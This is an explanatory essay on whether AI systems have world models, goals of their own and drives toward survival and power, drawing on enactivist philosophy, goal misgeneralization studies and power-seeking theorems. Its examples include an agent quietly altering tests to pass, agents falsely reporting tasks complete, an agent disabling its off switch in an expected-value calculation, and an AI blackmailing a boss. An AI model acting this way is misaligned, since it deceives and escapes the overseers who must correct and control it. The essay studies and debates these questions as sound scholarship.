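Researchers can test whether a network has a world model by looking inside it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, October 2026) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It was given only lists of moves, without a board or the rules, yet researchers could read the position of every piece from the activity inside the network. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had built a model of the board and was using it.

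Another network learned from taxi rides in Manhattan and predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, its performance collapsed. They reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions and found it full of impossible streets and flyovers.

The training data seem to explain much of the difference. An Othello network trained on random games passed tests of whether it represented the board coherently, but one trained on human championship games did not. Random play reaches strange positions that good players avoid, just as sensible taxi drivers avoid pointless detours. A network therefore tends to learn only as much about how a world works as it needs to fit its training data.

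Language models have the same weakness. In one experiment, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable, but only 13% when it was improbable. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, though their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is. Models also show "Potemkin understanding", in which they correctly define a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then make mistakes in applying it that no person who could define it would make.

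This is where the sceptics have their best case. A long plan against people who resist would be full of unfamiliar situations, and few texts describe how such a plan succeeds. Suppose it takes 200 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of getting through without a mistake is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Human opponents would make this worse by looking for the situations the agent handles badly, as players did when they found a way to beat a superhuman Go program.

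But an agent can also notice and fix its mistakes. If it fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% a step, and its chance of success rises to 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. How well agents cope with novelty therefore depends heavily on how well they check their own work. The evidence is mixed. Van Duijn and colleagues cite agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. They also note that agents struggle to keep track of where things are over long stretches of NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. An agent can partly compensate by keeping a map or notes in a file, or by running a test after each action. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggests that the weakness is shrinking, though those games do not include people trying to stop the player.

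Van Duijn and colleagues found almost no research on what happens inside a model while it works as an agent. Nobody yet knows whether a model forms a more coherent picture of the world by acting in it and seeing the results. Further training could have that effect if it exposed agents to enough strange situations, as training on random games did for the Othello network.

### Dangerous machines that understand little

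Some people accept that AI lacks understanding but still fear it. The computer scientist Mark Bishop, whom Afflictor quotes, uses Searle's Chinese room to argue that computers will never replicate the human mind, but he still sees a danger in automation without consciousness.

Denning expects networks of AI agents to develop a machine intelligence that falls short of human general intelligence but can still cause severe problems for people. He considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines. His reason is the same gap in understanding that is supposed to make AI harmless. People leave most of what they mean unsaid and rely on shared context. If machines cannot understand that context, and people cannot understand what the machines have learned, it may be impossible to align the machines reliably with what people intend.

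Geoffrey Hinton worries instead that a system could understand perfectly well what people meant and not care. A system that cared but misunderstood might be easier to correct, provided people noticed the mistake in time and could still switch it off. Denning accepts nearly everything the sceptics say about what machines fail to understand, but he still concludes that we do not yet know how to live safely with them. The "severe problems" he has in mind do not have to amount to a takeover.

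## What it means for a machine to have its own goals

Even a very capable machine will not take control from people unless it pursues something that brings it into conflict with them. According to one version of the imitation argument, AI cannot do this because it has no goals of its own. The best case for that claim comes from biology, where its defenders hold that goals began with life because only living things have anything to gain or lose.

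### Autopoiesis

The Chilean scientists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self-production", to describe how every living cell keeps producing itself. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes it as three processes that depend on one another. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids such as DNA. The proteins then fold into shape and the fats assemble into membranes, but only if conditions inside the cell are right. Proteins in the membrane, which the metabolism also made, maintain those conditions by letting nutrients in and waste out. If any of the three processes stops for long, the others fail too.

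A cell, like a candle flame, lasts only as long as it has fuel. But the cell uses energy to build the structures that let it keep using energy, while a flame doesn't build its candle.

*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, in Quanta Magazine, recounts a conflict in self-production that Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, pointed out in 2005. A cell must be open to its surroundings to take in the matter and energy it needs to produce itself, but it must close itself off to remain a separate thing. It therefore has to keep adjusting what it lets through, depending on its own state and on what is outside.

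This makes some things good for the cell and others bad. A bacterium in water changes direction when the sugar concentration around it falls and keeps going when the concentration rises, so on the whole it moves towards food. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps the self-production going, and a poison that dissolves the membrane is bad for it, whether or not anyone has ever observed a bacterium.

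### The argument from self-production

Di Paolo belongs to the enactive school of cognitive science, which traces the mind back to this kind of self-maintenance. The school's argument that machines lack goals of their own has three premises.

1. A system has goals of its own only if some outcomes are good or bad for the system itself.
2. Outcomes are good or bad for a system only if it must keep producing itself and can fail to.
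3. Present AI systems do not produce themselves.

Therefore present AI systems have no goals of their own.

The third premise is hard to dispute. Factories make the chips, technicians keep the power on and developers run the training. Heylighen points out that if the electricity failed, an AI system would stop without doing anything to restore the supply. Jaeger adds that people can store an algorithm, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works. A model would run exactly as before after ten years on a disk, but most living cells would not survive being stored that long.

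Self-production is the first of three differences that Jaeger finds between organisms and algorithms. The second is embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. In a cell the two are inseparable, because the cell makes the enzymes that read its DNA by reading that DNA. A comparable computer would need a program that built the processor it ran on.

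Jaeger's third difference is that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must first work out what the problem is. Algorithms, he argues, operate in a "small world" of formatted data and well-defined problems. This claim is less plausible now that AI systems solve most of ARC-AGI-3's games without being told the aim. Jaeger also expected that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms would affect the world only through people. AI agents now run commands themselves, at least on anything a computer controls. Neither development affects his point about self-production, which doesn't depend on how well a system performs.

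A critic could reply that organisms did not choose their goals either. Natural selection gave animals hunger, much as training gives a model its tendencies. Defenders of the biological view can answer that a bacterium needs sugar because of how it works now, and would need it even if it had come together by chance, whereas the error measure that shaped a language model plays no part once training is over. That difference is real, but the tendencies that training left in the model's weights can still steer what the system does, whether or not anything is at stake for it.

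### Testing language models for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, test language models against three conditions for being an agent, which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and a colleague had set out in 2009:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: what counts as success or failure follows from the system's own conditions for continuing to exist.
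- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does, and is not merely pushed around by its environment.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. A patient in a nurse's care is alive and benefits from the care, but is not acting, because the nurse provides it.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, language models fail the test of individuality because people create and maintain them. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the weights, the text passing through them or the chips they run on. The models fail the test of normativity because their standard of success comes from outside and nothing happens to them when they don't meet it. They partly pass the test of interactional asymmetry, because a prompt starts them but everything they write becomes part of their next input. An agent with notes, plans and tools comes closer to passing, since it produces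 much of the text that determines its next step.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model's output is "purpose-structured" without being purposeful. The output resembles purposeful action because people with purposes wrote the training text. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, conclude the same about newer tools that manage calendars or find the best monitor to buy.

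Barandiaran and Almendros say that models never notice their own mistakes unless someone prompts them to check. This part of their evidence has weakened, because developers now train models to check their own work and many agents run tests without being asked. Defenders could answer that this checking is just another trained routine, with nothing at stake for the model. But if nothing a model does could count against their view, the view is of little use for predicting what the model will do.

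The second premise of the enactive argument also has to account for people who starve themselves in protest or die for a cause. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that living things can maintain more than a body. A person's habits form a network that lasts only because the person keeps acting on them, and that network creates standards of its own. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher has an identity to maintain as well as a metabolism. But if a network of habits can give rise to goals, it is less obvious that a network of software never could. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of a "genuine digital agency". Jaeger thinks that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

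Di Paolo calls a machine with a stake in its own existence a "free artifact". He imagines a robot that keeps its skills only by using them. Using them can make it overheat, so it has to balance practice against rest, and it needs the same skills to cool down and recharge. Asked to do a job, such a robot might ask whether it could wait until tomorrow. When he taught at the University of Sussex, Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars. He considers such a machine conceivable, so his argument applies to present technology and not to every possible machine.

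### Borrowed goals

Heylighen reaches a similar conclusion by comparing how animals and AI systems are selected. Animals that failed to look after themselves left no descendants, while people keep the AI systems that please them. He therefore calls language models "allopoietic", because they produce something other than themselves, and "allotelic", because their goals come from others. Humans, and probably other mammals, instead have what he calls "autotely", the ability to set goals based on their own values.

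Heylighen accepts that AI systems can have preferences. A language model learns from text and human feedback to consistently favour some answers over others. He calls these "acquired preferences" and distinguishes them from the "inherent values" of a living thing. He also accepts that a model can set goals that serve a user's goal. For example, an agent told to organise a conference may make it a goal to find a hall, even if nobody mentioned one. He denies only that the model could have decided, for reasons of its own, that there should be a conference.

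### Goals as patterns in behaviour

On a rival account, having a goal means behaving in a certain pattern, whether or not anything is at stake for the system. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Someone who takes this stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Nobody could work out a chess program's next move from the voltages in its chips, but a player who assumes that the program wants to win will expect it to move its queen out of danger, and will usually be right. For Dennett, a system that people can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

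A common objection is that this attributes goals to too many things. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, note that some broad definitions of an agent would include thermostats and even soap bubbles. They reserve the word "agential" for self-producing systems, which so far include only living ones. They call current AI agents merely "agentic", meaning that they appear to pursue goals.

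One way to answer the objection is to ask how much assuming a goal improves predictions of a system's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares the explanation that a system is pursuing some goal with the explanation that it is a device following a rule without one. The paper counts the system as goal-directed if the first explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable.

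Suppose a robot mouse passes ten junctions in a maze, each with two ways to go, and takes the shortest route to a piece of cheese. A device that turned at random would do this with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Now suppose instead that the mouse is heading for one of 20 places, all equally likely, and that it picks the correct turning 90% of the time. The probability of the same route is then at least

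1/20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.017

The goal explanation does about 18 times better, even though its probability was divided among 20 possible goals. A fixed list of turns would predict this run perfectly but would fail if the mouse started from another place. For a thermostat, the rule "switch on below 20 degrees" predicts everything that a supposed desire for warmth would predict, so adding the desire doesn't improve the prediction.

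Other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how far a system keeps the same preferences from task to task. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking people for guidance. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail. They regard all three as separate from intelligence, so a highly intelligent system that asked permission at every step would score low on independent operation. They want regulators to limit these traits and suggest measuring and adjusting them through the network's internal activity, but they have not yet shown that this works.

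*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews several similar schemes. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders grade systems by how they interact, how autonomous they are and how well they adapt. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use autonomy, effectiveness, the complexity of a system's goals and the range of tasks it can handle. Neither scheme requires the system to be alive.

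The biological and behavioural accounts answer different questions. The biological account explains how anything comes to matter to a system, while the behavioural account helps people predict what the system will do. Someone who wants to know whether an AI agent is dangerous needs that prediction.

### Three meanings of an independent goal

People who ask whether AI could have "independent" goals may mean any of these:

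- a self-originated goal, which comes from the system itself
- an unintended goal, which differs from what the system's makers wanted
- a resistant goal, which the system keeps pursuing when people try to stop it

These can come apart, as some familiar cases show.

| Case | Self-originated? | Unintended? | Resistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Only if badly installed | No |
| Guided missile | No | Sometimes | Yes, against its target |
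| Computer virus | No | Sometimes | Often |
| Company | Disputed | Often | Often |
| Soldier following an illegal order | No | Depends on whose intentions count | Depends on who tries to stop him |

A thermostat compensates for an open window but doesn't resist someone turning its dial. If someone installs it above a radiator, it will keep the air around itself at 20 degrees and leave the rest of the room cold, which nobody wanted.

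A heat-seeking missile doesn't care about anything, yet it corrects its course each time its target tries to evade it. Some early ones could lose the aircraft and head for the sun, because their designers had built them to follow heat, which the sun also gives off.

Computer viruses copy themselves, and many also hide from antivirus software or disable it. They resemble living things in these ways, but they build none of the hardware they run on, so by Jaeger's standard they are not agents. The Morris worm, a self-copying program released in 1988, brought thousands of machines to a standstill by copying itself onto them again and again, though its author apparently did not mean it to do damage.

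Companies are harder to classify. Fourie describes a long dispute about whether they have intentions. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company's decision-making rules turn the intentions of individuals into a decision of the company itself. Manuel Velasquez objected that only people have intentions and that we merely treat companies as if they did. In one respect, a company is more like a living cell than a language model is, because it replaces its own staff, pays for its own upkeep and collapses if it runs out of money. But a regulator who tries to stop a company from polluting a river faces the same legal opposition whether French or Velasquez is right.

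A soldier ordered to burn down a village has plenty of goals of his own, but this one came from his commander. The villagers are in as much danger as if he had thought of it himself. The commander intended the act, but the state that trained the soldier had forbidden it. The soldier would probably stop if the commander told him to, but perhaps not if the villagers begged him. It therefore matters whose intentions a goal departs from and who tries and fails to stop the soldier from pursuing it.

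### How training can produce unintended goals

One route is reward hacking, which Heylighen relates to Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

Suppose developers reward a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. Repairing the code properly works in 60% of attempts, and quietly changing the tests works in 95%. Reinforcement learning would therefore lead the agent to change the tests more and more often. The developers did not want this, but the agent did not originate the goal either, since they rewarded it for passing the tests.

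Unintended goals can also arise when the score is correct. Imagine an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin lies at the right-hand end. Two rules would work equally well:

- "go to the coin" scores 10
- "go right" scores 10

Both rules lead to the same moves and the same points, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. Which of them the network learns depends on which is easier for it, and going right doesn't require it to recognise a coin. Now suppose the coin is equally likely to lie at either end:

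- "go to the coin" still scores 10
- "go right" scores (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 on average

An agent that learned "go right" now walks away from the coin half the time. It walks as well as before, but it is pursuing the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end, still dodging enemies. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal. Further tests suggested that the agent had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall at the end.

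*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes an agent that was trained on 100,000 levels and collected the moved coin in 59.13% of cases. A program that only moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its way. In one level, the trained agent got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues' agent did somewhat better than one that treated the coin as invisible, so it may have learned a little about coins.

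More varied training helps an agent learn the intended rule. If the coin in the corridor lies at the left-hand end in 2% of training levels, "go right" scores 9.8 on average and "go to the coin" scores 10, so the reward favours going to the coin. In the real game, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere.

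However, developers can use this remedy only if they know which differences matter. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had shown whether the goal was defined by colour or shape. Training an assistant on human approval leaves a similar ambiguity between helping users and pleasing them, and developers would find it much harder to construct every case in which the two differ.

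Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people mostly care about food, love and other things that used to lead to descendants. Heylighen similarly describes animals' tastes as stand-ins for fitness that occasionally fail, as when an animal eats a sweet but poisonous fruit. Those who argue from biology therefore already accept that selection can produce goals that differ from what it selects for.

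Training can also produce resistant goals. An agent that gave up at the first error would be of little use, so developers reward agents that find another way when a file is missing or a program crashes. This strengthens a general tendency to get past obstacles. The agent may then treat a person who tries to stop it as another obstacle, unless training has also taught it to treat people differently. Developers try to teach this, but the CoinRun experiments give some reason to doubt that the lesson will always carry over to unfamiliar situations.

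### What a takeover requires

If the biological argument is sound, present AI systems have no self-originated goals. But a takeover doesn't require any. A goal that came from a user, a badly chosen score or a gap in the training cases would be enough, if the systems kept pursuing it when people tried to stop them.

AI systems would therefore have to keep pursuing the goal despite people's attempts to stop them. The goal could be one that people intended, since someone might order AI systems to seize power and then find that nobody, including that person, could call them off. In most scenarios, though, the goal would also be unintended, because people have less reason to stop a system that is doing what they want.

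The imitation argument's premise that an AI needs its own goals to take over is therefore plausible only if "its own goals" means resistant goals. A lack of autopoiesis doesn't rule out resistant goals, because a missile has them without autopoiesis.

The biological side's best answer is that AI systems hold borrowed goals weakly. Heylighen writes that, outside interactions with users, acquired preferences lack the persistence of biological values. Taking over a society would presumably require sticking to a plan through many setbacks, and a system with nothing at stake might give up. This may be true, but it is a prediction about behaviour and does not follow from the definition of autopoiesis. The software around the model can also supply the missing persistence by storing the goal in a file and adding it to the model's input at every step.

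Barandiaran and Almendros see the lack of agency as a possible safety feature. They write that a system that could create its own norms might accept human commands but would also be "open to revolt". They worry more that automated systems will take over work from people who could have disobeyed. Rulers who depend on soldiers have to consider that the soldiers can refuse to burn down a village, whereas a machine refuses only if whoever trained it wanted it to.

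Jaeger wants people to focus on harmful and deceptive uses of existing narrow AI, not on rogue machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that AI systems have any will to survive, but she told Quanta Magazine that even systems that are "just role-playing" could do catastrophic harm if they had access to people's bank accounts.

Heylighen thinks the alignment problem consists mainly of harm that AI does while serving its users. He imagines a user who asks an AI for help because he is about to lose his job. The AI looks for compromising information about the user's boss and uses it to blackmail the boss into keeping him on. The AI in this example does harm without having a goal that it originated. Heylighen expects developers to be able to train AI not to do such obvious wrongs.

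## Survival and power as evolved drives or as means to other ends

Nearly all animals try to stay alive, and many compete for dominance. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that AI will do neither, because both tendencies come from natural selection, which AI never went through. If they are right, a system could outdo people at everything and still have no reason to take control from them. Their opponents reply that a system can seek survival and power without any instinct for them, because both help with almost any task.

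### The evolutionary argument

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun suggest that people expect intelligent machines to be domineering because intelligence and dominance went together in human history. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals rise in the group and have more offspring. But intelligence, like horns, can help an animal dominate others without making it want to. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species do fight over females, so Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

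The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate. But the argument also depends on the claim that only natural selection can produce behaviour that serves survival or dominance, and the elephants don't show that. A function that evolved in animals can sometimes be produced in other ways, as when engineers build cameras that form images like eyes do.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, uses the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* as his example. HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer, learns that the crew plan to disconnect it, kills most of them, and pleads for its life when the survivor removes its memory. Boudry thinks such stories give machines the instincts of animals. He expects real AI systems to acquire those instincts only if people let them evolve through blind natural selection.

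In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An animal's goals are drives that persist across situations and belong to a self that tries to go on existing, while a digital system's goals are narrow, context-dependent targets with no self behind them. He makes the same distinction about deception. When a moth's wing pattern fools a bird, the genes for the pattern are more likely to spread. A deployed language model gains nothing comparable from fooling a user, so Boudry says it shows only the appearance of deception, though he grants that the appearance can be worrying enough.

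Boudry also says that AI systems will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. That is true of a model without a prompt, but an agent in the middle of a long task keeps working without a new one. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that one AI product may consist of dozens of models that each run briefly and then stop, leaving no lasting entity with drives of its own. Even so, the task may last longer than any of the models working on it, and the argument against Boudry depends on what the task requires.

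### Survival as a means

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that AI systems would strongly tend to preserve themselves unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. He argued that an intelligent agent is usually better able to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it survives, keeps its goals unchanged, improves its abilities and acquires resources. Many different agents would therefore probably pursue these goals as means to their own ends, a claim that philosophers call instrumental convergence.

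An AI might seek survival or power as a means to other ends. Stuart Russell's example is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

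Suppose an agent always chooses the action with the highest expected score. It scores 100 if it finishes its task and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. The agent could disable the off switch, but doing so would lower its score by 1 point.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 100 = 80
- Disable the switch: 100 − 1 = 99

The agent disables the switch, although it earns no points for surviving and has no fear of being off. Its designers could subtract 30 points for interfering with the switch. Disabling it would then earn 99 − 30 = 69 points, which is less than 80, so the agent would leave the switch alone.

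More generally, the agent disables the switch whenever

p × V > c + d

where p is the chance that someone switches it off, V the value of the task, c the cost of disabling the switch and d the penalty. In the example, p × V is 20 and c is 1, so any penalty above 19 is enough. But the designers have to choose the penalty before they know every task the agent will face. If a task is worth 1,000, leaving the switch alone yields 800, and disabling it yields 1,000 − 1 − 30 = 969. The penalty also loses force if the agent can expect to escape it. If people notice only half of all interference, the expected penalty in the original example falls to 15, and disabling the switch wins again by 84 to 80.

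The calculation assumes that the agent has information about the switch, can reliably disable it and has no goal except a higher score. Language models do not normally choose their actions by doing this kind of calculation. Training that rewards them for finishing tasks might still give them a tendency to disable such switches, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Ezequiel Di Paolo's enactive school rejects Hinton's argument. According to Quanta Magazine, it holds that self-preservation cannot be a subgoal, because a system that really cared about anything would care about its own existence first. This may be true of systems that care, but the agent in the example disables the switch without caring about anything.

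The two kinds of self-preservation nevertheless differ in practice. An animal that has just eaten still runs from a predator, whereas an agent that stays on only to finish a task has no reason to resist being switched off once the task is done, or if another copy will finish it. An agent with an open-ended task, such as keeping a company profitable, would never reach the point where being switched off no longer mattered.

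### The power-seeking theorem

One hand-picked example cannot show that most goals favour staying switched on, so in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a general proof. They wanted to know whether people worry about power-seeking only because they treat machines like people, as LeCun and others had suggested.

In a simple example, an agent's choices can end in four ways. The agent is off in one and on in the other three, doing something different in each. If each outcome is given a value at random, without favouring any of them, all four are equally likely to be the best. There is then a three in four chance that the agent must stay on to reach the best outcome.

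Counting gives the same result. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Being off has the highest value in six of them, and an outcome in which the agent is on does in the other 18.

The proof uses swaps of this kind. If an arrangement of values makes being off the best outcome, swapping the value of being off with that of another outcome makes staying on best. Every arrangement that favours being off therefore has at least one partner that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues used this to prove that at least half of the arrangements favour avoiding shutdown. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised this to at least three-quarters for a small environment with one "off" state and three other states where the agent could stay for good.

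Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it in a state s by

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from there on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The formula averages over many possible goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

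Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it can be in. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4. Power rises because having more options makes it more likely that one of them suits the agent's goal.

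The video game Pac-Man has thousands of possible outcomes. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one fixed screen, while a living player can still reach all the other outcomes. Most rules for scoring the outcomes therefore make it best to stay alive, even though few resemble the game's real score. The 2022 paper suggests that perhaps only one scoring rule in a million would make it best to die immediately.

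The shutdown result depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Rewards depend only on the state.
- The agent always acts in the best possible way for its rewards.
- It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future.
- Being off is a single state that it can never leave.
- "Most" goals means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with every arrangement counting equally.

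Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### What counting goals can predict

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) shows that the theorem depends heavily on how being off is described. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a group of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three outcomes outside it, the best of the 12 outcomes lies outside Dreamland for only a quarter of agents. The same counting that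 predicted resistance to shutdown then predicts that most agents will accept shutdown.

A defender of the theorem can answer that a sensible agent would value all nine kinds of sheep-counting about equally, which makes Dreamland a single outcome again. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer. But then nobody can count an agent's options without first knowing which differences matter to the agent, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

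Thorstad also objects that what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the goals a particular agent will have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts would make him a robber, and including blackmail and murder produces many more swaps that would make him a criminal. These possible swaps don't make him any more likely to become one, because his upbringing didn't give him values at random, and developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random either.

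The best reply is that training can go wrong without being random. Langosco and colleagues' agent in CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level rather than to reach the coin, because the coin was always at the end during training. Thorstad accepts such cases but notes that they involve very simple systems, and he expects misunderstandings to become rarer as systems learn from more varied data. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario Russell had imagined. The answer shows that the model could recognise the plan as wrong, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do in a long task when a forbidden step would help it succeed.

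The theorem shows that a tendency to avoid shutdown can come from the structure of a task, without evolution or a human-like character. Predicting how a particular AI system will behave also requires knowing what its training has taught it to pursue.

### Fetching the coffee

Melanie Mitchell thinks the argument about instrumental goals is wrong about how intelligence works. She told Quanta Magazine that if you ask someone to get you a cup of coffee, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them.

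The formula for the off switch leads to the same conclusion. Suppose fetching coffee is worth 100 points and takes five minutes, with a 0.1% chance that someone switches the robot off in that time. Disabling the switch would gain 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points and lose 1, so even a robot that cared only about coffee would leave the switch alone. Minsky's imagined machine misjudges a similar trade-off. When Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science, and needed far less than a planet's worth of computers.

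Larger tasks give more reason to seek power and prevent interference. Someone asked to build the world's largest chain of coffee shops would raise money, hire lawyers and try to keep rivals from buying the company. Developers want AI agents to take on longer and more valuable tasks, and someone is more likely to interrupt a longer task.

Cost isn't the only thing that restrains people. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He distinguishes three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often combine:

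- Power would help many agents to achieve their goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control for good.

Only the last claim leads to a takeover, and it is by far the hardest to defend. Most people seek some money and influence, but few would want to rule the world even if they could. An AI agent with similar scruples might behave the same way. This is a more promising defence than the evolutionary argument of Zador and LeCun, who expect AI to be safe because it lacks certain human motives. Thorstad's bank example instead suggests that AI would be safe if it had other human motives, such as scruples.

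Mitchell, following an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, says the idea of a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences comes from the large corporation. Chiang asked what kind of entity would use up the world's resources for a single aim, and answered that a company serving its shareholders would. The comparison may explain why the fear appeals to people in the technology industry. It also gives the other side an example, since a company has no survival instinct but often fights attempts to close it. But evolved people do the fighting, so the example doesn't show what a machine would do without them.

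### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires might be random and asks whether Bostrom's conclusion would follow. He imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia and randomly sets how much it wants each possible outcome. Sia always chooses the action with the best expected result. If Bostrom is right, most sets of desires should lead Sia to seek survival, resources and greater abilities.

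When Sia makes a single choice between two actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if one would make Sia rich. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because he doesn't think the money is worth the time it would take.

Gallow does find three tendencies in more complicated decisions. Two of them are that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, and that it tends to choose actions that lead to further choices. For example, if Sia can either take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others, today's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so Sia will usually wait.

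Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. The possible results are *a* with the old desires, *b* with the old desires, and *a* with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be the best, Sia will prefer to keep its desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent does not have to preserve its goals to be rational in choosing means.

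None of these tendencies is a general drive to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices than the safe option, so if Sia's desires are random, it will usually choose to play.

Gallow adds that one outcome may be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion will choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but seldom choose either. He concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false", and that it gives at most weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

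The best answer is in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which works with a similar model. If one option lets an agent bring about everything that another would, and more, then the smaller option is better for no goal and worse for many. In practice, options seldom compare this way. Control of a bank and control of a laboratory each allow things that the other doesn't, so nobody can say which gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney accepts that, for this reason, instrumental convergence often predicts little.

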